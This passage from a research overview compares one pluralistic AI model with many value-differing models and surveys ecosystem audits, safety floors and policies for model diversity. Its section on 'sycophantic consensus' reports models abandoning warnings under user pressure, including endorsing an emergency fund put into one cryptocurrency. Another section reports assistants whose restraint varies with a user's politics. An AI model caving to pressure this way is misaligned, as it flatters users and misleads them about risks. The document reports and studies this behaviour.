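Neither study directly measured lasting change in human values. Hodel and West's experiment had no human participants, and perplexity is a poor measure even of a model's values. If one test sentence in 10,000 defends arranged marriage, a model could lose the ability to defend the practice with hardly any change in its average perplexity. Wright and colleagues counted claims about the world, most of which a person could accept without changing any moral view, and they did not study people who read those claims.

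Models' writing and people's values can also change separately. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the technical loop, in which models train on generated text, from a social loop, in which people and institutions choose which machine-written contributions to keep. A community could ignore a narrowing of models' output, or adopt a chatbot's way of talking about family or work while the model stayed the same.

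Lu and Van Kleek's claim that a plurality of models lets values evolve therefore needs a different kind of test. Researchers could assign some people to use one model and others to use several that differ in values, then survey both groups before the experiment, just after it, and a year later. This experiment would still miss changes that spread through friends or take a generation to appear.

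## One pluralistic model compared with many different models

Suppose 60% of a population thinks a frail parent should move into a care home (view A), and 40% thinks the family should look after the parent at home (view B). Everyone asks an AI for advice. A developer could serve both groups with one model that samples its answers in those proportions, one that always sets out both views, or one that each user can steer toward either view. Alternatively, two developers could each offer a model with a fixed view, one with view A and the other with view B.

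### How often people get their own view

If the model samples its answers, A holders get view A 60% of the time and B holders get view B 40% of the time. Across the population, the chance that a user gets their own group's view is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52.$$

The table compares this with the other designs.

| Design | A holders who get A | B holders who get B | All users who get their own view | Users who see the other view |
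|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model that always gives A | 100% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| One model that samples | 60% | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| One model that shows both views | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One model with perfect steering | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two models with perfect sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two models that users pick by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Sampling gives fewer people their own view than always answering A does, but it sometimes gives B holders theirs. Perfect steering and perfect sorting have identical results. Sampling, steering and sorting produce the same overall mix of answers, 60% A and 40% B, so a researcher who looked only at that mix could not tell them apart.

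Neither steering nor sorting works perfectly in practice. If a steerable model answers A by default and only half the B holders tell it what they want, 80% of all users get their own view, but the other half of the B holders don't. Sorting depends on people choosing the model that suits them. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left one and 64.2% of conservatives the right one. If A holders sorted themselves as well as those liberals and B holders as well as those conservatives, 79% of users would get their own view.

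### Is one's own view the right goal?

A daughter making a decision about her mother may reasonably want advice that starts from her own values. But the advice can't match her view if she hasn't formed one, and if she has, she may want to hear the best objection to it.

How an AI should respond also depends on who the decision affects. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people have a lasting disagreement about values, a system should sometimes present several positions, sometimes personalise its answer and sometimes refer the dispute to a participatory process. The daughter's question suits a personalised answer. A council that must choose between funding care homes and paying family carers needs one policy for everyone, and an AI that tailored its answer to each councillor's views would leave the council as divided as before.

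*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes a different goal, giving answers that people on both sides approve of. Suppose 95% of A holders and 20% of B holders approve of an answer that defends care homes, while 80% of A holders and 75% of B holders approve of one that sets out both views. Balanced approval favours the second answer, even though A holders like it less. The researchers collected 208,152 judgements from 7,434 people and found that the default answers of every model except Grok got more approval, on average, from liberals than from conservatives. One model could meet this goal without any steering, but both sides might also approve of an answer that ignores a third view.

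The evidence about what users want is mixed. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want AI that flatters them and keeps them in echo chambers. But a 2026 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, found that people trusted and preferred overly agreeable models. People may dislike flattery in principle but still give flattering answers higher ratings.

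### Control and cost

A steerable model can represent far more combinations of values than two fixed models. In Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, a language model scores each candidate answer on several values, and a formula picks the answer closest to the user's profile. Suppose a user wants loyalty at 0.9 and liberty at 0.3. If the answer recommending a care home scores 0.2 and 0.9, and the one recommending care at home scores 0.8 and 0.4, their distances from the profile are

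$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.92 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14,$$

so the user gets the second answer. With six values and seven levels of each, the method allows 117,649 profiles. But it can only choose among the candidate answers, and the language model's scores decide what counts as loyalty.

A steerable model also has one owner. If the company forbids advice about an older person's medicines, neither A holders nor B holders can steer the model to give it. If the model is wrong about who qualifies for paid carer's leave, both groups get the same wrong answer. The company can also raise the price, change the default answer or withdraw the steering feature. With models from two independent companies, a user who disliked such a change could switch, though such models often share training data and errors.

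Separate models cost more per user, especially for small groups. Suppose it costs $10 million to adapt a model to one view, and the country has a million users. One model for everyone costs $10 per user. If each group pays for its own model, each A holder pays about $17, each B holder pays $25, and each member of a group with 1% of the users pays $1,000. A small group may therefore get better access from one steerable model, if that model already represents the group's view well.

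A single model has one owner, so it is clear who is responsible for a bad answer. But a steerable model is harder to check than a fixed one, because it can treat each kind of user differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a way to detect such differences. Scripted users who differed only in their political identity talked to six AI assistants about five topics, including abortion, Catalan independence and pineapple on pizza. Each user revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The researchers found that an assistant's restraint on political topics could depend on the user's politics. A steerable model could similarly give a direct answer to users who hold one view and an evasive answer to users who hold another.

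### Modular Pluralism

Some designs combine features of one model and many. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system in which a main model works with several smaller "community" models. The researchers made six community models by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on news and social media with left, centre or right leanings. The main model can use them in three ways:

- To show a range of views, it summarises comments from all six.
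- To adopt a requested perspective, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that.
- To match a population, it calculates answer probabilities separately after reading each comment, and the system averages them according to each community's share of the population.

Suppose the main model gives view A a probability of 0.9 after reading a comment from A's community and 0.2 after reading one from B's. The weighted average is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, close to the population's 0.6.

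In the original tests, the system increased coverage of different values by 68.5% on average. It also brought answers to international survey questions 14.9% closer to people's answers. The gain was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), probably because the community models had learned mostly from American sources. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures brought answers for Nigeria and Kenya 6.7% closer on average. A community can therefore improve its own representation in the system without retraining the main model.

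The main model still determines what users read. On average, its answers reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained nothing from them. B's community could train its own model and still find its view missing from the final answer, and a user couldn't easily tell whether the community model or the main model caused the omission.

Running the extra models also costs money. Six of them add 42 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of a 400-billion-parameter main model but more than three times the size of the 13-billion-parameter Llama model in the tests.

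Later studies found that a single model can often do better. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health questions, such as whether to refuse a vaccine. In all eight post-trained models tested, telling the model to reflect diverse views covered more values than using the community models did. With ChatGPT, coverage was 32% with the instruction and 18% with the community models. Community models that had learned from political news may have had little to add about health. Modular Pluralism did relatively better at matching a population's spread of answers.

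In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a single 3-billion-parameter model to list several viewpoints. The model earned a higher reward for matching more of the viewpoints in a reference list and for avoiding repetition. In the care example, listing view A twice in different words would cover only half of the reference views and count as repetition. The trained model scored 19.1% higher than a modular system, but the main test used the same collection of viewpoints as the training, which gave it an advantage.

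*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that reinforcement learning also made one model easier to steer than Modular Pluralism, but only with labelled examples of the same kind of question. Modular Pluralism needs no new labels, so it may still suit a community that has plenty of writing but no labelled examples.

### Ensembles and interfaces with several voices

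Another approach uses prompts to make one model simulate a population. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) gave a language model many profiles describing traits such as political ideology or attitude to risk, and had it answer survey questions using each profile. They then used a statistical method to select a small group of profiles and weight them so that their combined answers matched the public's.

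Matching the 60/40 split on a single question is easy, because any group of profiles does so if those that choose A have a combined weight of 0.6. It is harder for the same weights to predict answers to new questions. On 14 rounds of a US survey, the average squared error on new questions was 0.014, or a typical error of roughly 12 percentage points in an answer's share. Each survey cost about $0.80.

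Like Collina and colleagues' competing providers, the combination can succeed where no single model would, but it matches only the total. A profile that includes a preference for care at home might also include opinions that no real person with that preference shares, so the method is better suited to estimating survey results than to advising individuals.

An interface can instead show users the separate voices. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing several personas side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. They argue that a single polished answer discourages people from thinking further and hides disagreement, while several partial answers make them compare. In the care example, one persona could describe a daughter exhausted after two years of caring, and another could describe a father who wants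 to die at home.

This design costs little because the personas usually run on the same model, and it gives each user more contact with disagreement than steering does. But it doesn't protect against the model's errors, and someone has to choose the personas. If four personas have different names but all favour care homes, they could put more pressure on someone who holds B than one assistant would. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated people.

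Several voices also take longer to read, and users may learn to ignore a persona that always objects. Another study that Ghosh and colleagues cite found that models can drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns. Ghosh and colleagues call for long-term trials comparing these interfaces with ordinary chatbots, because researchers have mostly evaluated pluralistic systems with automatic scores or expert ratings.

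### A model that agrees with everyone

Suppose a model agrees with whoever is talking to it. It tells every A holder to choose a care home and every B holder to keep the parent at home. Its answers split 60/40 overall, so it passes the test for distributional pluralism, and its row in the table would match the one for perfect steering. But the users did not ask it to take their side, and none of them hears an objection.

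Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, call this tendency "sycophantic consensus". They wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a claim involving contested values and then insists on it without new evidence. In one example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user replies that the model is being too cautious, and the model then endorses the plan.

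The researchers ran all 198 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them with GPT-4o, and three people coded the replies. Each reply to the user's pressure received a score of

$$S \times G \times R.$$

$S$ is 1 if the model acknowledges that its view is only one perspective, and $G$ is 1 if it points out the conflict with other views or evidence. $R$ is 1 if the model justifies keeping its position or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if its reasons are mixed, and 0 if it gives in. The score is the product of the three, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

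| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that had a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that gave in to pressure | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models did best on claims that evidence could settle and worst on personal and professional matters. This is a problem for pluralism because people's values often differ most on those matters.

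The figures probably overstate how often the models were wrong to agree. A third of the claims in the full set were broadly correct, so moving towards the user's view was sometimes reasonable. The coders also had to count a change of position as giving in whenever the reason for it was unclear. Most importantly, the researchers did not have people with opposing views ask the same question, so the study does not directly show a model agreeing with both sides.

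The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) comes closer to that test. Just before the 2026 US midterm elections, 160 people in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts political questions, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point.

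A few answers changed much more. ChatGPT's answer to one Michigan Democrat scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of the 576 answers to questions about how to vote made such a recommendation. These preliminary results suggest that ChatGPT already adapts its political answers to its users, but only slightly on average.

### Would many models sort users into camps?

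Two models with different views avoid sycophantic consensus only if each keeps its position under pressure. Even then, users who choose the model that shares their view hear disagreement only if they also ask the other one. If 20% of users do, the remaining 80% get the same one-sided advice that a sycophantic model would have given them.

Some current models give opposite political answers when forced to choose. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports a test in which the research team Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name a candidate in each of 479 US elections. When they named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. But both models refused hundreds of times, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question at all. The test used the developers' programming interfaces, so it does not show what ordinary users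 would see.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small difference between models could grow. People with different politics choose different models, and each model learns from its own users' feedback and then attracts more users with similar politics. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. People went back 71% of the time to a model they had previously preferred.

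Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated ratings, one with an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other with an audience that was 90% Republican. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. The two copies of a small Qwen model answered 41% of the questions differently, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. Some of these differences may be random, but in every run the copy with Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

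The researchers also simulated 5,000 users and four models over many rounds. In some settings, small initial differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback. Nobody has shown that real users and companies behave this way.

Several factors limit how far users have sorted themselves among models by politics. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude, so people with opposing politics still often use the same model. Users may also misjudge a model's politics. Free Systems reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models available in late summer 2025, despite its owner Elon Musk's politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that chatbots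 on conservative social media sites performed unevenly, so some users may have to choose between a model that matches their politics and one that works well.

A single personalised model could reduce sorting, because people would have less reason to leave. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that included each user's party. After this training, telling Mistral that the user was a Democrat instead of a Republican changed between 19% and 24% of its answers, compared with 3% to 4% for Qwen. But personalisation could also divide people within one product, and outsiders would find that division harder to see.

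Companies could instead train their models on pooled feedback from all groups. In a single run with a small Qwen model, full pooling reduced disagreement between the two copies from 31.9% to 3.8% of questions. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to decide whose preferences the pool represents. In the care example, pooled feedback would favour view A by 60 to 40, so both models could learn to recommend a care home. Users would no longer be in separate camps, but people who hold view B would lose the only model that shared it.

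## What pluralism requires of the model ecosystem

Whether people with a less common view can find a model that suits them depends on the model ecosystem, meaning all the models in use and their developers, users and suppliers. The table lists five conditions an auditor could check an ecosystem against, with a possible measure of each and a way for a company to score well on it without meeting the condition.

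| Condition | Possible measure | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Models differ in ways that matter to users | Share of contested decisions on which widely used models give different advice | Train models to differ only on known test questions |
| Minorities can find and afford suitable models | Approval of the best affordable model in the worst-served group | Define groups so broadly that satisfied people outnumber the rest in each one |
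| Users can switch | Time and money needed to get equally good help elsewhere | Offer a data export that no competitor's product can read |
| Dependence on common components is visible | Share of usage for which developers name the base model, teacher models and data suppliers | Name only the immediate parent model |
| Affected people can contest how models classify their world | Share of objections that lead to a change or a reasoned refusal | Accept trivial objections and reject serious ones with a standard reply |

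Averages can make an ecosystem look more pluralistic than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a model can express many views overall by agreeing with every user. An auditor should therefore compare models' advice to users who have not revealed their own views.

Averages can also hide badly served minorities. If $M_g$ is the set of models that group $g$ can find and afford, and $a_{g,m}$ is the share of the group that approves of model $m$'s advice, the measure for the worst-served group is

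$$\min_g \max_{m \in M_g} a_{g,m}.$$

Suppose 60% of users want advice that favours care homes, 39% want advice that favours family care, and 1% want advice from their own religious tradition. If the best models they can afford have approval rates of 90%, 80% and 30% respectively, the average is 85.5%, but the measure is 30%.

When some developers don't disclose which base models they build on, each base model's share of usage can only be narrowed to a range. If developers trace 40% of usage to Qwen and 20% to other base models, and disclose nothing about the remaining 40%, Qwen's share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

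### Contesting a model's categories

Two models can give opposite advice and still describe the choice in the same terms. One might recommend a care home and the other family care, while both treat "independence" as living without relatives. Neither would represent the view of a family that sees independence as keeping one's place in the household.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, by Rashid Mushkani, calls this kind of problem "ontological flattening". An ontology here is a system's working assumptions about what exists, what can be measured and what counts as evidence. Flattening has four conditions:

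- People contest the meaning of a concept, or its meaning depends on context or history.
- The system reduces the concept to a fixed category, measure or rule.
- The system erases disagreement and uncertainty or treats them as noise.
- Affected people have no meaningful way to challenge or revise the result.

All AI systems simplify, and Mushkani accepts this if developers limit each system's scope, explain their choices, keep a record of dissent and let people appeal.

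In one of Mushkani's case studies, 12 people rated 60 places on 20 streets, and a model used their ratings to score about 45,000 street images for inclusivity. People associated inclusivity with accessibility, activity, acceptance, safety and belonging, but the model could shift its meaning towards visible aesthetics, because photographs can't show some of these qualities, such as whether shopkeepers make strangers welcome.

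In another case, people proposed 634 concepts for good public spaces, and workshops narrowed these to six criteria. Participants made 37,710 comparisons between images, and training reduced each pair's judgements on several criteria to one preferred image. People favoured the trained model's images over the original model's, but neutral judgements remained common. A neutral judgement could mean that two criteria conflicted or that the image showed too little, and a forced choice loses that information.

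These cases come from Mushkani's own projects on streets and public spaces, so they illustrate flattening without showing how common it is elsewhere.

Mushkani proposes an audit framework called Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance, which covers five dimensions:

- **Ontological openness:** Can affected people contest categories, labels and measures?
- **Epistemic inclusion:** Does lived experience count as evidence alongside expert knowledge?
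- **Procedural authority:** Can participants pause, veto or appeal a decision, or only comment on it?
- **Evaluation pluralism:** Do published results include disagreement, neutral answers and refusals to answer?
- **Lifecycle accountability:** Who handles objections and revisions after release?

Auditors mark each dimension as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown, and cite the evidence. They do not give a numerical score, and they record their disagreements instead of averaging them. Suppose a city buys an AI adviser on elderly care, and the adviser's developer holds a workshop with local families. The workshop is evidence of epistemic inclusion, but it is evidence of procedural authority only if its conclusions bind the developer or a named person has to respond to them.

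The people an AI system affects most may have the least power over it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities that police watch most closely have the least ability to correct the model.

Nobody has yet shown that different auditors would reach the same conclusions with this framework, or that using it improves decisions. It also takes a lot of effort from communities, so Mushkani treats payment, translation and accessibility as requirements.

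### The AI Pluralism Index

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI producers on four equally weighted pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. The index counts only public evidence. For instance, a producer earns credit for an advisory board that publishes its remit and minutes, but not for a press release about the board.

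Many items score 0, 0.5 or 1. Items that involve counting, such as supported languages, use a logarithmic scale. If a company supports $n$ languages and the 95th percentile among the producers is $r$, its score is

$$\frac{\ln(n+1)}{\ln(r+1)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. If $r$ is 99, a company with nine languages scores 0.5, so going from nine languages to 99 earns only as much as the first nine did. A language counts only if the company has translated at least three of four things: the interface, the help pages, the policies and the channel for appeals.

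The hardest problem is missing evidence. If $C$ is the share of items with evidence and $S$ is the average score on those items, the score over all items must lie between

$$CS \quad \text{and} \quad CS + (1-C).$$

In the pilot, which used evidence up to September 2025, OpenAI had the highest score on known items, 0.32, with evidence for about 40% of items. Anthropic came second, with a score of 0.20 and evidence for about 28% of items. If coverage was similar across the four pillars, OpenAI's full score could be from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. The lower figure in each range treats every unknown item as 0, and the upper figure treats it as 1. Because the ranges overlap, the pilot cannot show which company is more pluralistic.

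Mushkani recommends that governments use the lower figure when they buy AI and require evidence for a minimum share of items. This rewards disclosure, but a company could still publish impressive procedures without following them. The index gives more credit for outside audits and incident reports, which are harder to fake.

The index measures how companies govern their models, not how much the models differ, so ten companies could all score well while selling adaptations of the same base model. The index is more informative about switching, because it gives credit for guarantees that users can export their data or connect to other services.

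### Letting communities align models

In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that consultation changes little if a company keeps the final decision. They note that Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for its models, but carried only one of the principles they voted for into its later models. Peter and Devlin want alignment to depend on the context of use, leave room for disagreement and give affected people real power. They apply these ideas to two hypothetical products and get nearly opposite results.

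One product is a video game whose characters come from many communities. Each community would train its own LoRA module, a small set of parameter changes that a game company can add to a shared base model. The community would license the module and could withdraw it if a storyline was demeaning. Peter and Devlin cite a Māori community that licenses data about itself in a similar way. Communities would not have to agree with one another, and a dissatisfied subgroup could make its own module.

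For the other product, a chatbot that informs voters, Peter and Devlin reject separate models for each political party because these could create echo chambers. They want parties, citizens and independent monitors to help design one system that shows a range of views. They suggest that the loss of variety from preference training could be useful here, because it would give voters more consistent answers. An ecosystem can therefore need many models for one purpose and a single, jointly governed model for another.

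Neither product exists, so the proposal is untested. Many communities lack the money, time or expertise to train a module, although universities or public funders could provide tools. Even with a module, the base model's owner still controls it, and many of the base model's errors remain. Letting every community align a model as it likes would also let communities that advocate violence do so.

### A floor that every model shares

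A common safety floor is a set of rules that apply to every model, whatever its other values. It removes some differences between models by design, and a mistake in it affects everyone. But without one, a single dangerous model could harm people who never chose to use it.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a demanding minimum standard for models. Models should aim to be competent while remaining factually accurate, honest and respectful of the law. Beyond that, they can differ in language, manners and how they make legitimate trade-offs between values. Kazeev and Phan argue that training on preferences alone would reproduce people's faults, since people often reward flattery over correction. Where bribery is normal, for example, a model that followed local preferences might help users arrange bribes.

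Others would leave more of the content open. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to remain safe while users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. They distinguish guidance a user has authorised from goals someone else imposes for the user's own good. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that models need certain structural abilities whichever values they follow. For instance, a model that reversed its advice whenever a user reworded a question could not reliably serve either side of the care-home debate.

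The table shows how some possible common rules could protect pluralism or narrow it.

| Rule | How it could protect pluralism | How it could narrow pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help build weapons of mass destruction | Stops one model's users from harming everyone else | A crude filter could block chemistry lessons |
| Do not state falsehoods | People can trust facts from a model whose values they reject | Whoever judges truth could treat a contested belief as an error |
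| Obey the law | Stops models from helping users bribe or intimidate others | A government could outlaw a minority's views |
| Let humans correct or stop the model | People can revise its values later | Whoever controls the off switch could shut down an unpopular model |

The rules can also conflict. Kazeev and Phan distinguish between laws that require a model to leave something out and laws that require it to state a falsehood. A model can obey the first kind and, where the law allows, tell the user that something is missing. If a government requires the model to endorse a false claim, the developer must break the honesty rule or leave the market.

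It therefore matters who sets the floor. Companies can act quickly, but nobody elected them. Legislatures have more authority within their own countries, but their rules differ, and an international agreement may have to be vague for everyone to accept it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* suggests a procedure that any of them could follow: name the excluded claim, explain which right or danger justifies the exclusion, record who decided and who disagreed, and allow an appeal.

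A common rule could specify a result, such as blocking requests for weapons, and let developers reach it in different ways. If every developer used the same filter, one trick could defeat them all.

### The UK's proposal on human control

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

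- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Human control is compatible with a wide range of values. A Catholic model and a secular one could both let people correct them, which would help each community revise its model later. But the proposal does not settle which humans should have control. If only the base model's developer could intervene, every community that adapted the model would depend on that company. If a government could intervene for any reason, it could silence models that criticised it.

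Incident reports that name the base model could reveal shared components. If a hospital's assistant and a bank's assistant failed in the same way, for example, their reports might show that both used the same model. Independent checks could also reveal shared faults, but if every country used the same tests, developers might train their models to pass them and so make the models more alike. Small developers would also need affordable checks.

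Keeping AI from bad actors conflicts most sharply with diversity. A strict policy could restrict open-weight models, since anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Many community and national models are built from open weights, so restricting them could improve security but leave minorities with fewer choices.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. These findings strengthen the case for common limits but also make it risky to require everyone to use the same methods. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, which may show whether the compact would specify results or methods.

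The proposal also faces political obstacles. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States planned to press G20 members not to create new institutions to govern AI, while Canada wanted to balance innovation with public trust and safety. The G20 cannot force members to comply, though national regulators may cite its language. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) describes a growing split that may make agreement between the largest AI powers especially difficult.

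### Policies that could make models differ

A safety floor limits how models can differ but doesn't give anyone a reason to make them different. Hodel and West propose three stages of policy to create that incentive.

Their first stage, which they consider the most feasible, is transparency about systems' goals, outputs, training data and training procedures. A useful disclosure would also cover human ratings, because Ali and colleagues found that the choice of raters and how developers combine their ratings can change a model's behaviour.

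Next, regulators would monitor how similar models are across the ecosystem. Hodel and West think this could give early warning of a decline that ordinary benchmarks might miss. The warning would be only as reliable as the measure of similarity, and researchers still disagree about which baseline to use.

In the last stage, governments would reward difference. They could subsidise specialised models that use less common data, serve minority communities and give answers unlike those of mainstream models. They could also limit the dominance of individual models. A subsidy based on difference alone would be easy to exploit, since a model that gave bizarre medical advice would differ from all its competitors, so funders would also need to check accuracy and ask the intended users whether the model helped them.

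Hodel and West point to similar policies in banking. The United States has a policy of preserving banks that serve minorities and exempts credit unions from federal income tax, and the EU protects the coexistence of banks with different owners and aims. These policies show that governments can support variety in an industry, but banks with different owners may still make the same bad loans, just as AI companies with different owners may sell models with the same faults.

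Each policy for AI would address a different source of sameness.

| Policy | What it could change | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | Reliance on a few companies' base models | Teacher models and example answers |
| Public funding for local example answers and ratings | The values that models learn in post-training | The base model's factual errors |
| Interoperability and data export | Users' dependence on one provider | The models themselves |
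| Competition policy | The concentration of users in a few companies | Base models and teachers that competitors share |
| Access to new training data | Gaps in what models know | Developers' choices about how to use the data |

A public model is the most expensive of these options, and fine-tuning it on answers from the usual teacher models could remove much of the variety it adds. Paying local people to write example answers and judge responses would be a cheaper way to change a model's values, but protecting against shared factual errors would still require a different base model.

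Interoperability means products from different companies can work together. A user could take years of saved preferences from one assistant to another. In Collina and colleagues' model of competition, this would make switching easier and so strengthen the guarantee that users get good advice. Laukkonen and colleagues also mention markets for "middleware", software that sits between a user and a model. A religious group could offer middleware that adjusts a general assistant's answers, although the assistant's owner might block it unless a rule required access.

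Competition policy could stop a dominant company from buying its rivals or signing exclusive contracts with schools. It would do less about hidden links between models, such as shared teacher models. The evidence on dominance is also mixed, since the dominant supplier in Liu and Han's simulation did not make other models' styles more like its own.

Open data can help or harm diversity. A digitised archive of Thai newspapers could help a small developer build a model that is accurate about Thai history. But if every developer adds the same archive, all their models may learn those newspapers' outlook. A community could instead license its archive selectively, as in the Māori example, but then fewer models would learn about that community.

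### Measures in force and objections to new ones

Most of these ideas are still proposals, including the Manchester Compact, monitoring of similarity across the ecosystem, and subsidies for difference. Some governments already fund models, as Singapore does with SEA-LION. Stan reports that the EU's AI Act is in force, that the EU is enforcing its Digital Services Act against ChatGPT and other platforms, and that its Cyber Resilience Act took effect in September 2026. The AI Act's documentation and oversight duties could make some shared components more visible, but the Act does not require models to differ in their values.

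Cost is a serious objection to funding a separate model for each group, because the smallest groups would need the largest subsidy per person. A government with a fixed budget might help more people by making one model easier to steer than by funding 50 separate ones. Compliance costs money too, and a volunteer project might shut down if it can't afford the kind of team a large company can hire to document its training data.

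Each separately adapted model needs its own safety tests, and the Thai and Nordic models that Chae and colleagues tested were easier to misuse than the American model they came from. Detailed disclosure could also help attackers, who could look for a flaw in one base model and use it against every product listed as using it. Developers could give the full details to a regulator and publish only the names of the main components, but outsiders could then check less.

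The evidence that these policies would work is also weak. Hodel and West's experiments used small models and randomly divided data, so they cannot show how much a subsidy for real communities would achieve. In a small trial, a government could pay two communities to write example answers, adapt the same open-weight model separately for each, and ask members to compare the adapted versions with the original without knowing which was which. If members preferred the original, the government would have reason not to fund the same approach for 50 communities.
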